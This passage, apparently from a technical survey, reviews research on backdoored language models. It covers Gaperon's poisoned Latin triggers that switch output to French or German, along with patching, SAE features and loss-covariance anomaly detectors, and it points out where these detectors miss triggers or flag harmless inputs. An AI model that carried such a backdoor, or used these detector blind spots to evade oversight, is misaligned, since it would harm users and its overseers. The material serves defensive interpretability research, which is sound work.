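The fake triggers help separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of unfamiliar text, a distinction that was hard to make in the earlier experiments. If the trusted set contains no odd Latin phrases, the real and fake triggers are about equally unfamiliar, but only the real one sets off the backdoor. The match isn't perfect, because the model saw the real trigger 25,600 times in training. Still, the same comparison could be used to test an anomaly detector. If the detector flags prompts with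 real and fake triggers equally often, it is probably responding to the strange words.

For ordinary text without triggers, the researchers copied head activations from runs with a French context into runs with an English context and again measured the probability of the French continuation. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish. In the 8B model, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in the later layers, and any two languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads. The poisoning can't have created these "language heads", because Italian and Spanish have no trigger but depend on many of the same heads.

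### How large the overlap is

Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten trigger heads with the top ten language heads by using the *Jaccard index*, the ratio that Lindsey and colleagues used for features in different languages. If two sets of ten have $s$ heads in common, the index is

$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

because $s$ heads are in both sets and $20 - s$ are in at least one. Three common heads give 3/17, or 0.18, and eight give 8/12, or two-thirds. Lasnier and colleagues report values from 0.18 to 0.66 across the three models and two triggers, so between three and eight of the top ten trigger heads are also among the top ten language heads. In the 8B model, the values are 0.33 to 0.43, which means five or six heads.

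This overlap is far larger than chance would produce. The smallest model has 512 attention heads, so two random sets of ten would share 0.2 heads on average, and they would share three or more less than once in 1,500 draws. Chance overlap is even less likely in the larger models, which have 1,024 and 1,280 heads.

But a random draw from all heads is an easy baseline to beat. If only 50 heads had much influence on the next token, whatever the task, two random sets of ten from those 50 would share two heads on average. A stricter comparison would use heads that matter for some unrelated property of the output, such as whether the text is formal.

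In the 8B model, the trigger shares about as many heads with ordinary French or German text as the least similar pairs of natural languages share with each other. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that determine the target language in translation and those that preserve the meaning of the sentence. The top 5% of heads for each task had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which means that about 23% of each set is also in the other, and the paper describes the two sets as "mostly disjoint". The lowest overlap for the Gaperon triggers, three heads in ten, is not much higher. The comparison is rough because the sets differ in size and come from different models, but it suggests that the low end of the range is weak evidence of reuse.

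Lasnier and colleagues also acknowledge that the cutoff of ten heads is somewhat arbitrary. The index counts every head on the list equally, regardless of the size of its effect.

### When the signal forms and whether the heads are necessary

In a third experiment, the researchers patched the activations of whole layers at each token of the trigger. The signal that distinguishes a real trigger from a fake one formed at the last trigger token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. In the 24B model, it formed within the first four to seven of 40 layers. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception. Its signal first appeared at the end of the first trigger word and moved to the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

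The language heads are mostly in later layers, by which point the model has usually detected the trigger. The overlap between the top tens is therefore better evidence of how the model acts on the trigger than of how it detects it.

Patching shows that a head can carry information about the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on that head. Ablating the heads that the trigger and ordinary text share would test for this dependence, but Lasnier and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

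*Translation Heads* describes a similar test on ordinary translation, in which ablating about 1% of attention heads left models unable to write in the requested language. The paper used models from other families and a different task, but its result shows that a small group of language heads can be necessary for the right output language.

The Gaperon triggers might depend less on their language heads. The models trained on a great deal of French, so other components may be able to take over if the language heads are removed. The training data contained very little German, so the German trigger may have fewer backups. Most of the trigger's signal might also reach the output without passing through these heads. The evidence for the "hijack" in the paper's title is incomplete, because the trigger acts on some of the language heads but nobody has shown that the switch needs them.

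### The French trigger's path through the 8B model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They also tried the German trigger, but the results were too noisy to interpret.

Their measure is the average logit of a set of common French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.) With the trigger in place, the difference had a median of about 5.5. When the researchers replaced the trigger's token embeddings with random noise, it fell to about −0.9. They then restored one component at a time to its original activation and calculated how much of the gap this closed:

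$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupt}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupt}} \times 100\%$$

For example, a component that raises the difference from −0.9 to 3.1 closes 4.0 of the 6.4 points, a recovery of 62.5%.

The results suggest that the path has three phases. In the first, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recover only 20–25%. A list of the ten most important heads in the whole model could easily leave out all of these early heads.

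Kulumba and colleagues compared the real trigger with the same nine tokens in random order, which is a stricter control than new Latin words. With the tokens scrambled, none of the 128 heads they patched had a noticeable effect. The model preferred French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% of those with a scrambled one. A detector based only on which tokens appear would give both kinds of prompt the same score.

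The order of the words matters much less. If each word stays intact, four of the five rearrangements still switch the language more than 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, does so 69.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together in a way that depends little on their order.

In the second phase, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last trigger token, and no MLP block adds to it. Probes trained to distinguish French from English recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered prompts as English. Corrupting the last token's activation at any of these layers stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was still there.

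In the third phase, the MLP block in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this block alone recovers about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 make the next largest contribution, about 22%, but it varies a lot between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what those heads do. Lasnier and colleagues identify two heads that are active for both the French and German triggers, one of them in layer 17. But when Kulumba and colleagues set that layer's attention output to zero, the trigger still largely worked. This suggests that a head can stand out in a patching experiment even if the switch doesn't depend on it.

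### How secure the three phases are

Random noise is a crude way to remove a trigger. In six of the ten cases the researchers inspected, the noise made the model produce broken text, such as repeated characters or code fragments, instead of ordinary English. They therefore repeated the main measurements after replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words.

In the middle and late layers, corrupting the trigger with noise and corrupting it with English words gave results within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, however, restoring the last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words. The broad division into phases holds for both methods, but the exact layer where the signal arrives depends on which one the experimenter uses.

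Kulumba and colleagues call the last trigger token a "serial bottleneck" because corrupting it at any layer almost completely removes the switch. This is less surprising in the final layers, because a model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position, and corrupting that activation would disrupt almost any behaviour.

The result is more informative for the middle layers. The other eight trigger tokens are still intact there, and later attention heads could in principle reread them and rebuild the signal, but they don't. However, the bottleneck is a single position, and several heads or MLP blocks could do the same job there, so the finding is compatible with backup components for French.

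It is also a poor place to remove the backdoor, because the same activation carries everything else the model needs to continue the text. Corrupting it can make the model output nonsense.

The paper describes the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French, but the direct evidence for this is weak. The researchers calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. The paper acknowledges that the middle layers have no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. There is better evidence that the signal affects the output but that probes trained on French and English text don't detect it.

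Even this may not make the signal unusual. A triggered prompt consists of English text and three Latin words, and the French has not started yet, so a probe that classifies the prompt as English is roughly right. The probes in the middle layers might also classify an ordinary English request to translate a sentence into French as English until the model begins to answer. The paper's only natural comparison is with text that is already in French, so it can't distinguish a route peculiar to the backdoor from the normal way of preparing to change language. The comparison by Lasnier and colleagues has the same gap, since their language heads also come from contexts already in the target language.

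### What the backdoor reuses

One of the two papers finds that the trigger uses ordinary language heads, and the other finds a signal that ordinary language probes miss. These findings can both be true because the papers emphasise different parts of the path. The heads in the first result tend to come late in the model, while recognition happens early and the probes fail mainly in the middle.

Something about how the model recognizes the trigger must be new, because nothing in the model could have connected those three words with French before the poisoning. But it may be new only in a narrow sense, since attention heads that join fragments into words are useful for all text, and the early heads that respond to the trigger may do this for other words too. Neither paper tests what those heads do when there is no trigger.

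The evidence for reuse is strongest near the output, but even there it is incomplete. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP block processes the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way. But they did not repeat the patching experiment on ordinary French text, which they used only as a reference for the probes and directions. The block also has 14,336 internal units, so the trigger could increase the scores of French tokens through one group of units while French text does so through another. Ablating the units that matter most for the trigger, then checking whether the model can still continue a French text, would show how much the two groups overlap.

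Both papers measure the first token after the trigger, so their results explain how the switch begins. Once the model has written a few French words, its ordinary tendency to continue in the language of the preceding text may be enough to keep it writing in French. If so, the unusual part of the mechanism lasts only for those first few words.

The switch is still a mechanistic anomaly by Christiano's definition, even though the backdoor reuses most of the model's components. On a trusted set without triggers, a model like this continues in French because the text is in French or someone asks for French. When the trigger is present, neither reason applies. In the worked example, the word "kindly" likewise added a new cause for French output and left all the later steps unchanged.

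### What this could mean for a detector

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a backdoor detector could look for unusual activation patterns in components whose function is known, instead of searching for entirely hidden circuits. This is a reasonable inference from the overlap, but neither they nor Kulumba and colleagues ran an anomaly detector or used SAE features.

The overlap alone can't show whether those patterns would be unusual. Suppose a language head normally writes one pattern for English and another for French. If the trigger makes it write the usual French pattern, a detector whose trusted set includes French text won't flag that head. If the trigger makes it write a mixture of the two, the head could still appear on both top-ten lists, but its output could have a very large Mahalanobis distance.

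Kulumba and colleagues warn that a defence searching the middle layers for language-like signals would miss the trigger. This warning applies to detectors designed to find a specific kind of signal. Measuring distance from the trusted average doesn't require specifying the signal in advance, so a signal in an unusual direction could even make the trigger easier to catch. That would depend on how strong the signal is compared with the normal variation between prompts.

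A count of unseen SAE features would probably depend heavily on the layer and the trusted set. Just after the trigger, the count might rise because the dictionary has a feature for the trigger, but a fake trigger might raise it as much. In the last layers, the features that accompany French output would be familiar if the trusted set contained French, and the count could then miss the switch to French entirely. If the trusted set contained only English, the same features would raise the count, but so would a harmless request for a French translation.

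The Gaperon triggers are also a special case because they are fixed phrases, planted during pretraining, that redirect an ability the models already use all the time. A backdoor that a developer adds by fine-tuning, or one that responds to a situation instead of a phrase, might leave quite different traces.

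## Sparse features in the same backdoored models: detection without control

Patching whole heads and layers shows roughly where a trigger's signal travels, but not which features carry it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models to find features that detect a trigger, and tested whether those features also control the switch to French or German. Many features detected the triggers almost perfectly but often had no measurable effect on the output language.

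The researchers placed SAEs at three sites within a layer. The attention and MLP SAEs each rewrite the activations of a single block, and the third rewrites the *residual stream*, the running total to which every block so far has added its output.

### Why translation requests are the control that matters

For each target language, the researchers compared three sets of inputs:

- **Triggered prompts.** 5,000 English texts that were not in the model's training data, each with the trigger at the end.
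- **Translation requests.** 10,000 texts with an ordinary instruction to translate them into the target language.
- **Pretraining text.** 100,000 samples from the model's own training mixture, about 100 million tokens in all, with triggers removed.

Pretraining text alone would be a weak control. Suppose a feature is active whenever the context is in English and the model is about to produce French. This rarely happens in ordinary text but happens on almost every triggered prompt, so the feature would look specific to the trigger. Translation requests would show that it isn't, because they also lead from English to French without involving a backdoor. They also fill a gap in the two circuit studies, which didn't compare against any ordinary request to change language.

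However, the controls don't rule out that a feature is responding to unfamiliar wording. Neither set contains fake Latin triggers like those Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, a fuller version of their study of attention heads. A feature that responds to any odd three-word Latin phrase could therefore score almost as well as one that responds only to the real trigger.

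### How a feature qualifies

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a *detector* if it separates triggered prompts from controls. They call it a *causal handle* only if ablating it suppresses the switch or steering with it (adding its direction to the activations) makes the model switch without the trigger. A feature must be both to count as a candidate for the trigger's mechanism.

The measure of detection is F1. A feature fires if its activation is above zero. Precision, $P$, is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts, and recall, $R$, is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. F1 combines the two:

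$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One attention feature fires on 99.4% of prompts with the French trigger, but only 21.3% of its firings are on those prompts, so its F1 is 0.351. A residual stream feature has a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998, for an F1 of 0.999. With 5,000 triggered prompts, that precision means about ten false alarms in all the control data.

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common the anomalies are. With only 5 triggered prompts and the same 10 false alarms, the second feature's precision would have been 0.33. So a near-perfect F1 in this experiment doesn't mean that nearly every alarm would be correct in ordinary use, where triggers are much rarer.

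For the causal tests, the researchers took up to ten features with the highest F1 from each SAE. In the ablation test, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the candidate features to zero and let the model continue 100 triggered prompts. For steering, they used the same 100 English prompts without the trigger and changed the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

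where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $m_j$ is an estimate of its largest activation on clean prompts, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0.5 and 4. A language-identification program then labelled each continuation.

The reconstruction is imperfect, so inserting the SAE can stop the language switch before anyone ablates a feature. The researchers therefore report an ablation result only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts after reconstruction, and they measure the drop from that rate, not from the original model's. One residual-stream SAE shows why this check is necessary. One of its features detects the French trigger with an F1 of 1.000, but the SAE's reconstruction loses something the switch depends on, which is enough to reduce the rate of French from near-certainty to 0%. Without the check, ablating any feature in this SAE would have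 looked like a complete success.

### Detectors at every site, control at one

The clearest comparison of sites comes from layer 15 of the 8B model. For these SAEs, the researchers enriched the training data so that about 1% of examples contained a trigger, compared with about 0.02% in the ordinary mixture. Each value below is the best result from four SAEs with different sizes and sparsity settings:

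| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

A steering rate of 0.89 means that the model continued 89 of the 100 prompts in French without the trigger. The best values in a row can come from different SAEs, but one residual-stream SAE did well on every French measure. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, steering with one of its candidates reached a rate of 0.89, and ablating the candidates cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. After ablation, the model wrote English on 89% of those prompts, so ablation mostly restored the normal behaviour instead of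 producing broken text.

At the attention site, a feature can detect the triggers without controlling the backdoored behavior. In one attention SAE, a single feature detects both triggers with an F1 of 1.000. After this feature and the other candidates were ablated, the rate of French was 100%, compared with 97% before.

The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests a reason. By layer 15, the French trigger's signal is already in the residual stream, and no MLP block in the middle layers adds to it. An attention or MLP block can still respond to the signal, and its SAE can detect that response, but removing the response leaves the original signal in place for later layers. The difference between the sites may therefore depend more on how much an ablation can remove at each site than on the SAE features.

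A count of unseen features might flag a triggered prompt because of such an attention feature. The alarm would be correct, but the model would not need that feature to produce the French.

This split also occurs in models without known backdoors. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored thousands of features in two Gemma 2 models on how well the words that activate a feature match the words it promotes, and on how strongly it promotes them. Few features scored high on both. One feature activated on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school". Another did not activate on words for hair but could steer the model to write coherent sentences about hair. Features like the first were mostly in early layers, and features like the second were mostly in late layers.

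### The same F1 with different effects

Changing the layer, the language or the SAE's training data can change detection and control in different ways. These are the best results in the 8B model for JumpReLU SAEs, now taken across all three sites:

| Trigger | Layer | SAE training data | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
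| French | 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| French | 26 | Ordinary | 0.296 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| French | 26 | Enriched | 0.868 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| German | 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| German | 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| German | 26 | Ordinary | 0.266 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| German | 26 | Enriched | 0.743 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

With ordinary training data, the best detectors at layer 15 have an F1 of 0.946 for both French and German. Steering reaches 0.95 for French but 0.07 for German, and ablation produces a drop of 0.38 for French but 0.02 for German, so F1 does not predict which features will control the output.

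Steering produced German on 7 of 100 prompts. This result is especially weak because it is the best of up to 480 combinations of SAE, feature and strength.

Ablating features at layer 15 can affect the German switch. When the dictionary is trained on enriched data, doing so in the same model gives a drop of 0.92. The layer contained the signal in both cases, but the ten features selected from each ordinary dictionary did not isolate it.

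At layer 26, the ordinary dictionaries show the opposite pattern for German. Their features are poor detectors, but ablating them still gives a drop of 0.62. These may be features for German output in general, which would also fire on translation requests and so have low precision. If so, ablating them should also stop ordinary translation into German. The reported tests don't check this, so they don't show whether the intervention removes the backdoor or just the model's ability to write German.

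The results also depend on the type of SAE. The researchers tried Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. With enriched data at layer 15, these reached an F1 of 1.000 for French, but the best steering rate was 0.02 and the largest drop from ablation was 0.06. For German, ablation worked almost as well as with JumpReLU, with a drop of 0.90.

### Stopping a switch and starting one

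Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature to switch language, while steering tests whether the feature is enough to cause the switch. In the 1B model with ordinary SAE training data, the two results sometimes differed. At layer 8, steering produced French on 98% of clean prompts, but ablation reduced triggered French by only 5 percentage points. At layer 12, ablation reduced triggered German by 86 percentage points, but steering produced German on only 4% of clean prompts.

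A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that the trigger uses the feature. A feature counts as a causal handle if it passes either test, so a feature that can change the output can qualify even if it has no part in the backdoor.

German was usually much harder to induce than French. A separate series of residual-stream SAEs, trained on enriched data, covered almost every layer. With these SAEs, French steering in the 8B model peaked at 54% in layer 22, while German steering never exceeded 1%. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the model's training data. One feature may be too little to start a German response, even though removing part of the response can be enough to stop it.

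In an experiment added after the first version of their paper, Lasnier and colleagues found a related asymmetry when they ablated the attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language. For German, this made the correct continuation harder to predict than ablating random heads did, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. For French, it had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that these models default to French because their training data contained so much of it.

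A shared feature could also explain the poor German steering. In the residual-stream SAE with the strong French results, the feature that best detects the French trigger is also the best detector of the German one, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. A feature that fires for both triggers can't specify a language by itself. Such sharing is common in the 8B model, where 13 of 27 eligible layers have features that detect both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8. The 1B model has no such features in its 10 eligible layers.

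The other detail is that the scale factor $m_j$ comes from clean prompts. A perfect detector never fires on the control prompts, so its $m_j$ may be zero or nearly zero. If the researchers applied the formula literally, steering with such a feature would add almost nothing at any strength. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that the most selective detectors lack control. Ablation doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the attention and MLP detectors lack control.

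### Features that follow the choice of language

By layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, the final MLP block has already turned the trigger's signal into a preference for French tokens. The best French feature at this layer fires on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision is only 19%, and it mostly promotes common French words. Steering with the candidate features at this layer never produced French on more than 3% of prompts. Ablating all three did not stop the model from switching to French; the French rate was 77%, compared with 71% before. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as signs that the model has already chosen its output language.

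For attribution, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for French tokens over English ones. The three candidates were among the 20 features with the largest estimates on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. This made them "drivers" under the paper's definition, although neither intervention worked.

The definition of a driver is easy to meet. It ignores the sign of the estimate, so a feature that pushes against French can also be a driver. If fewer than 20 features are active at a token, every active feature with any estimated effect counts as a driver. The estimate also concerns a small change in the next token, while the ablation test measures the language of up to 64 new tokens. A feature can contribute to the preference for French even if removing it isn't enough to reverse that preference.

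### SAEs that never saw a trigger

All the results so far come from SAEs whose training data contained at least a few triggers. Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best F1 was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. This partly answers the objection that an SAE can represent only anomalies in its training data, because existing features can respond to a trigger that was absent from that data.

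Steering also worked. One residual-stream feature produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and another produced German on 93%. The German result suggests that the model's limited experience with German can't fully explain the earlier failures.

But the SAEs with these high steering rates failed the validity check. On triggered prompts, their reconstructions reduced the rate of French to 16% and German to 0%. They had learned directions that change the output language but lost the information that connects the trigger to the switch. That information must lie in the reconstruction error. An anomaly score based on the error could therefore catch the trigger if the error is larger on triggered prompts than on ordinary inputs, but the researchers did not test whether it is.

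At layer 26, detection was weak, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French. But some ablations at that layer were valid, and they reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. A dictionary without triggers can contain features that matter to the backdoor, but these features may be hard to pick out by when they fire.

### Finding the features without known triggers

Even the tests on SAEs trained without triggered prompts weren't blind audits, because the researchers used 5,000 known triggered prompts to calculate F1 and choose which features to test. An anomaly detector has only trusted inputs and perhaps some unlabelled ones, so it can't rank features this way. It could detect that a feature is rare, but not that the feature fires on every prompt with a particular trigger.

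In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and a clean copy, then selected the SAE features whose activations differed most. Because the prompts are identical, their unfamiliar wording can't by itself explain the differences. This method controls for unfamiliarity better than a comparison with ordinary text does, but it requires a clean copy, which an auditor is unlikely to have if the backdoor entered during pretraining.

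In Qwen3-8B, five features recurred in at least two of three backdoors, and the researchers tested them on four other backdoors. The features often worked much better in one direction than the other. Pushing the activations against one feature completely suppressed a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, but pushing towards the feature caused refusals on only 39% of clean prompts. Another feature induced false sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, but pushing against it didn't suppress that backdoor at all. Some features worked in both directions, so detection without control is not a general rule for backdoors.

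Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and applied it to others without retraining. This setup is closer to real anomaly detection because the classifier needs no triggered examples from the new backdoor. Its AUROC ranged from 0.601 to 0.807 across six models, well below the near-perfect separation in Gaperon with known triggers. The test compared clean prompts with triggered ones, so it doesn't show how the classifier would treat a harmless prompt with equally strange wording.

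A rarity score faces the same difficulty and has no known backdoor to guide it. The best Gaperon detectors fire so rarely on ordinary text that a count of unseen features could easily include them. But the larger dictionaries have 131,072 features, and harmless inputs may activate other rare ones. Antoun and colleagues measured false alarms for individual features chosen for their low false-alarm rate, not for a count across the whole dictionary.

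## Comparing inputs by how their losses respond to changes in the weights

Keenan and colleagues built a detector that doesn't use a dictionary or measure activations. They slightly change the model's weights many times and record how well the altered model still produces its original answer to each input. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, they write that inputs handled by the same mechanism should "move in sync". An input whose loss doesn't move with that of any trusted input is suspicious.

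### From training examples to trusted inputs

The method adapts *influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its data points counted slightly more. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss, or error, on training example $i$, and $\ell_j$ its loss on some other input. The influence of the first on the second is

$$-\nabla \ell_j(w^*)^T H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

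where $w^*$ is the vector of trained weights. The gradients $\nabla\ell$ describe how each loss changes with the weights, so two inputs influence each other if they are sensitive to the same weights. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move away from $w^*$.

In a neural network, $H$ usually has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. For a model with a billion weights, it would also have $10^{18}$ entries. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and calculating the covariance of the two losses across the samples. The negative of that covariance replaces the formula above.

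Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into an anomaly detector. They compare a suspect input with trusted inputs rather than with training examples, so they don't need the training data. And since nobody knows the correct answer for a suspect input, they measure the loss on the answer the model originally gave. If a backdoored classifier labels a dog as a bus, the loss depends on how much probability the altered model still gives to "bus".

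### The procedure step by step

1. Divide the trusted inputs into two groups, one to guide the sampling of weights and one for comparison.
2. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step lowers the loss on a few inputs from the first group, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.
3. After each step, record the loss on every comparison input and every suspect input.
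4. Correlate the suspect input's losses with those of each comparison input, average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 under five samples of the weights. If a second input has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 under the same samples, its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted input. If a third has losses of 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, its correlation with the trusted input is 0.

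For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average. An ordinary photograph of a dog should behave like the trusted photographs of dogs, but not necessarily like those of ships.

### Sharp and flat directions

Step 2 draws weights from a distribution that favours a low loss on trusted inputs and a short distance from $w^*$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the first preference and $\gamma$ that of the second. For two inputs $z$ and $z'$, the covariance of their losses is then approximately

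$$\mathrm{Cov}[\ell(z), \ell(z')] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^T\, \Sigma\, \nabla\ell(z'), \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. A direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda$ gets the weight $1/(\beta\lambda + \gamma)$. A direction is *sharp* if a small move along it quickly worsens the model's performance on trusted inputs, and *flat* if such a move makes little difference. The sampled weights spread far along flat directions and barely move along sharp ones, so flat directions count for more in the covariance.

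Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would disturb the model's ordinary performance, and routine testing would probably expose it. If the gradients of trusted inputs lie entirely in sharp directions and those of backdoored inputs entirely in flat ones, the covariance between them is zero.

They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. To capture 90% of the squared length of the gradients, they needed 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. The separation was only partial, though. Their condition for detection is

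$$R^2 A > 1$$

Here $R$ is the clean gradients' overlap with the trusted gradients divided by the backdoored gradients' overlap with them, and $A$ is the ratio of backdoored to clean variance under $\Sigma$. In the digit classifier, $R^2A$ was 1.15. The theory also treats the loss around $w^*$ as a simple bowl, which the researchers acknowledge is not strictly valid for neural networks.

### An example with two directions

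A made-up network has one sharp direction, with a curvature of 99, and one flat direction, with a curvature of 0. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the sharp direction gets a weight of 0.01 and the flat direction gets a weight of 1.

| Input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | (10, 0.1) | 1 |
| Ordinary new input | (8, 0.1) | Almost 1 |
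| Backdoored input | (0.5, 3) | 0.12 |
| Harmless but unfamiliar input | (1, 3) | 0.13 |

For the backdoored input, the covariance with the trusted input is $0.01 \times 10 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.35$. The variances of the two losses are 9.0025 and 1.01, so their correlation is $0.35/\sqrt{9.0025 \times 1.01}$, or about 0.12.

The example also shows why the detector uses correlation by default. If the backdoored gradient were ten times as long, its covariance with the trusted input would be 3.5, over four times that of the ordinary new input, but its correlation would still be 0.12. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs tend to have inflated variance.

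An unfamiliar input might be a chemistry question when the trusted set has no chemistry. Changing the weights that the model uses only for chemistry doesn't affect its loss on the trusted set, so the loss is flat in those directions, as it would be for weights used only by a backdoor. Any threshold that catches the backdoor with a reasonable margin also flags the chemistry question.

An input can get a low score even when the model processes it through all the usual steps. Suppose a Welsh question has the gradient (10, 3). Its sharp component is the same as the trusted input's, and its flat component comes from weights that the model uses only to read Welsh. Its correlation with the trusted input is 0.41, because the flat direction counts a hundred times as much as the sharp one. With a narrow trusted set, comparing inputs through the weights can therefore also mistake an unfamiliar input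 for one that uses a different mechanism.

Adding Welsh questions to the trusted set would make the weights for reading Welsh matter for trusted performance, so the trusted loss would no longer be flat in their direction. It would also give a new Welsh question similar inputs to correlate with, but averaging the correlations over the whole trusted set could hide this second benefit. If one of 100 trusted inputs has a correlation of 1 with the new question and the rest have 0.13, the average is only about 0.14. Averaging within groups of similar inputs and keeping the highest average would avoid this.

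### Whether harmless inputs really depend on flat directions

There is evidence that they can. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated the loss curvature of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model, over about 20 million tokens of text. They then removed the flatter directions from the weights of three layers.

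The edited model retained 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning but only 66–74% on mathematics. On factual questions without a source text, it retained 74–86%. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact, such as company chief executives, where it dropped by 78%, and changed little on common ones, such as a country's largest city. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

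A question about an obscure chief executive is harmless, but the model may answer it with weights that hardly matter for other text. Merullo and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that flat directions are a sign of something hidden. It doesn't show that this detector would flag the question about the executive, because they didn't measure correlations between losses.

For unfamiliar languages, the outcome may depend on the model. Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations in the language model Pythia-2.8B between the losses on words and on their translations, such as "She" and "elle". *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found that English training texts had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish queries about shutdown and water in a model with 810 million parameters. The influence grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters.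 A Welsh question might therefore correlate well with trusted English inputs in a large model and poorly in a small one.

An experiment with a related method shows how hard it is to separate mechanism from appearance. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) prove that the covariance is zero if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights. They trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular division and found covariances close to zero between the tasks and much larger covariances within each task. However, they gave each task its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms, so the inputs also differed completely in appearance, which could account for part of the result.

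In an image classifier, the same measure grouped photographs by content but also by texture, colour and layout. For example, a photograph of a fluffy coat correlated with photographs of fluffy animals. Adam and colleagues say the measure captures "functional correlation, not causation" and recommend using it to generate hypotheses to test with interventions.

### Backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The measure is the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

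$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta_{Acc}) + 1}{2}$$

$\Delta_{ASR}$ is the drop in the share of triggered images on which the attack succeeds, and $\Delta_{Acc}$ is the drop in accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by three percentage points scores 0.96.

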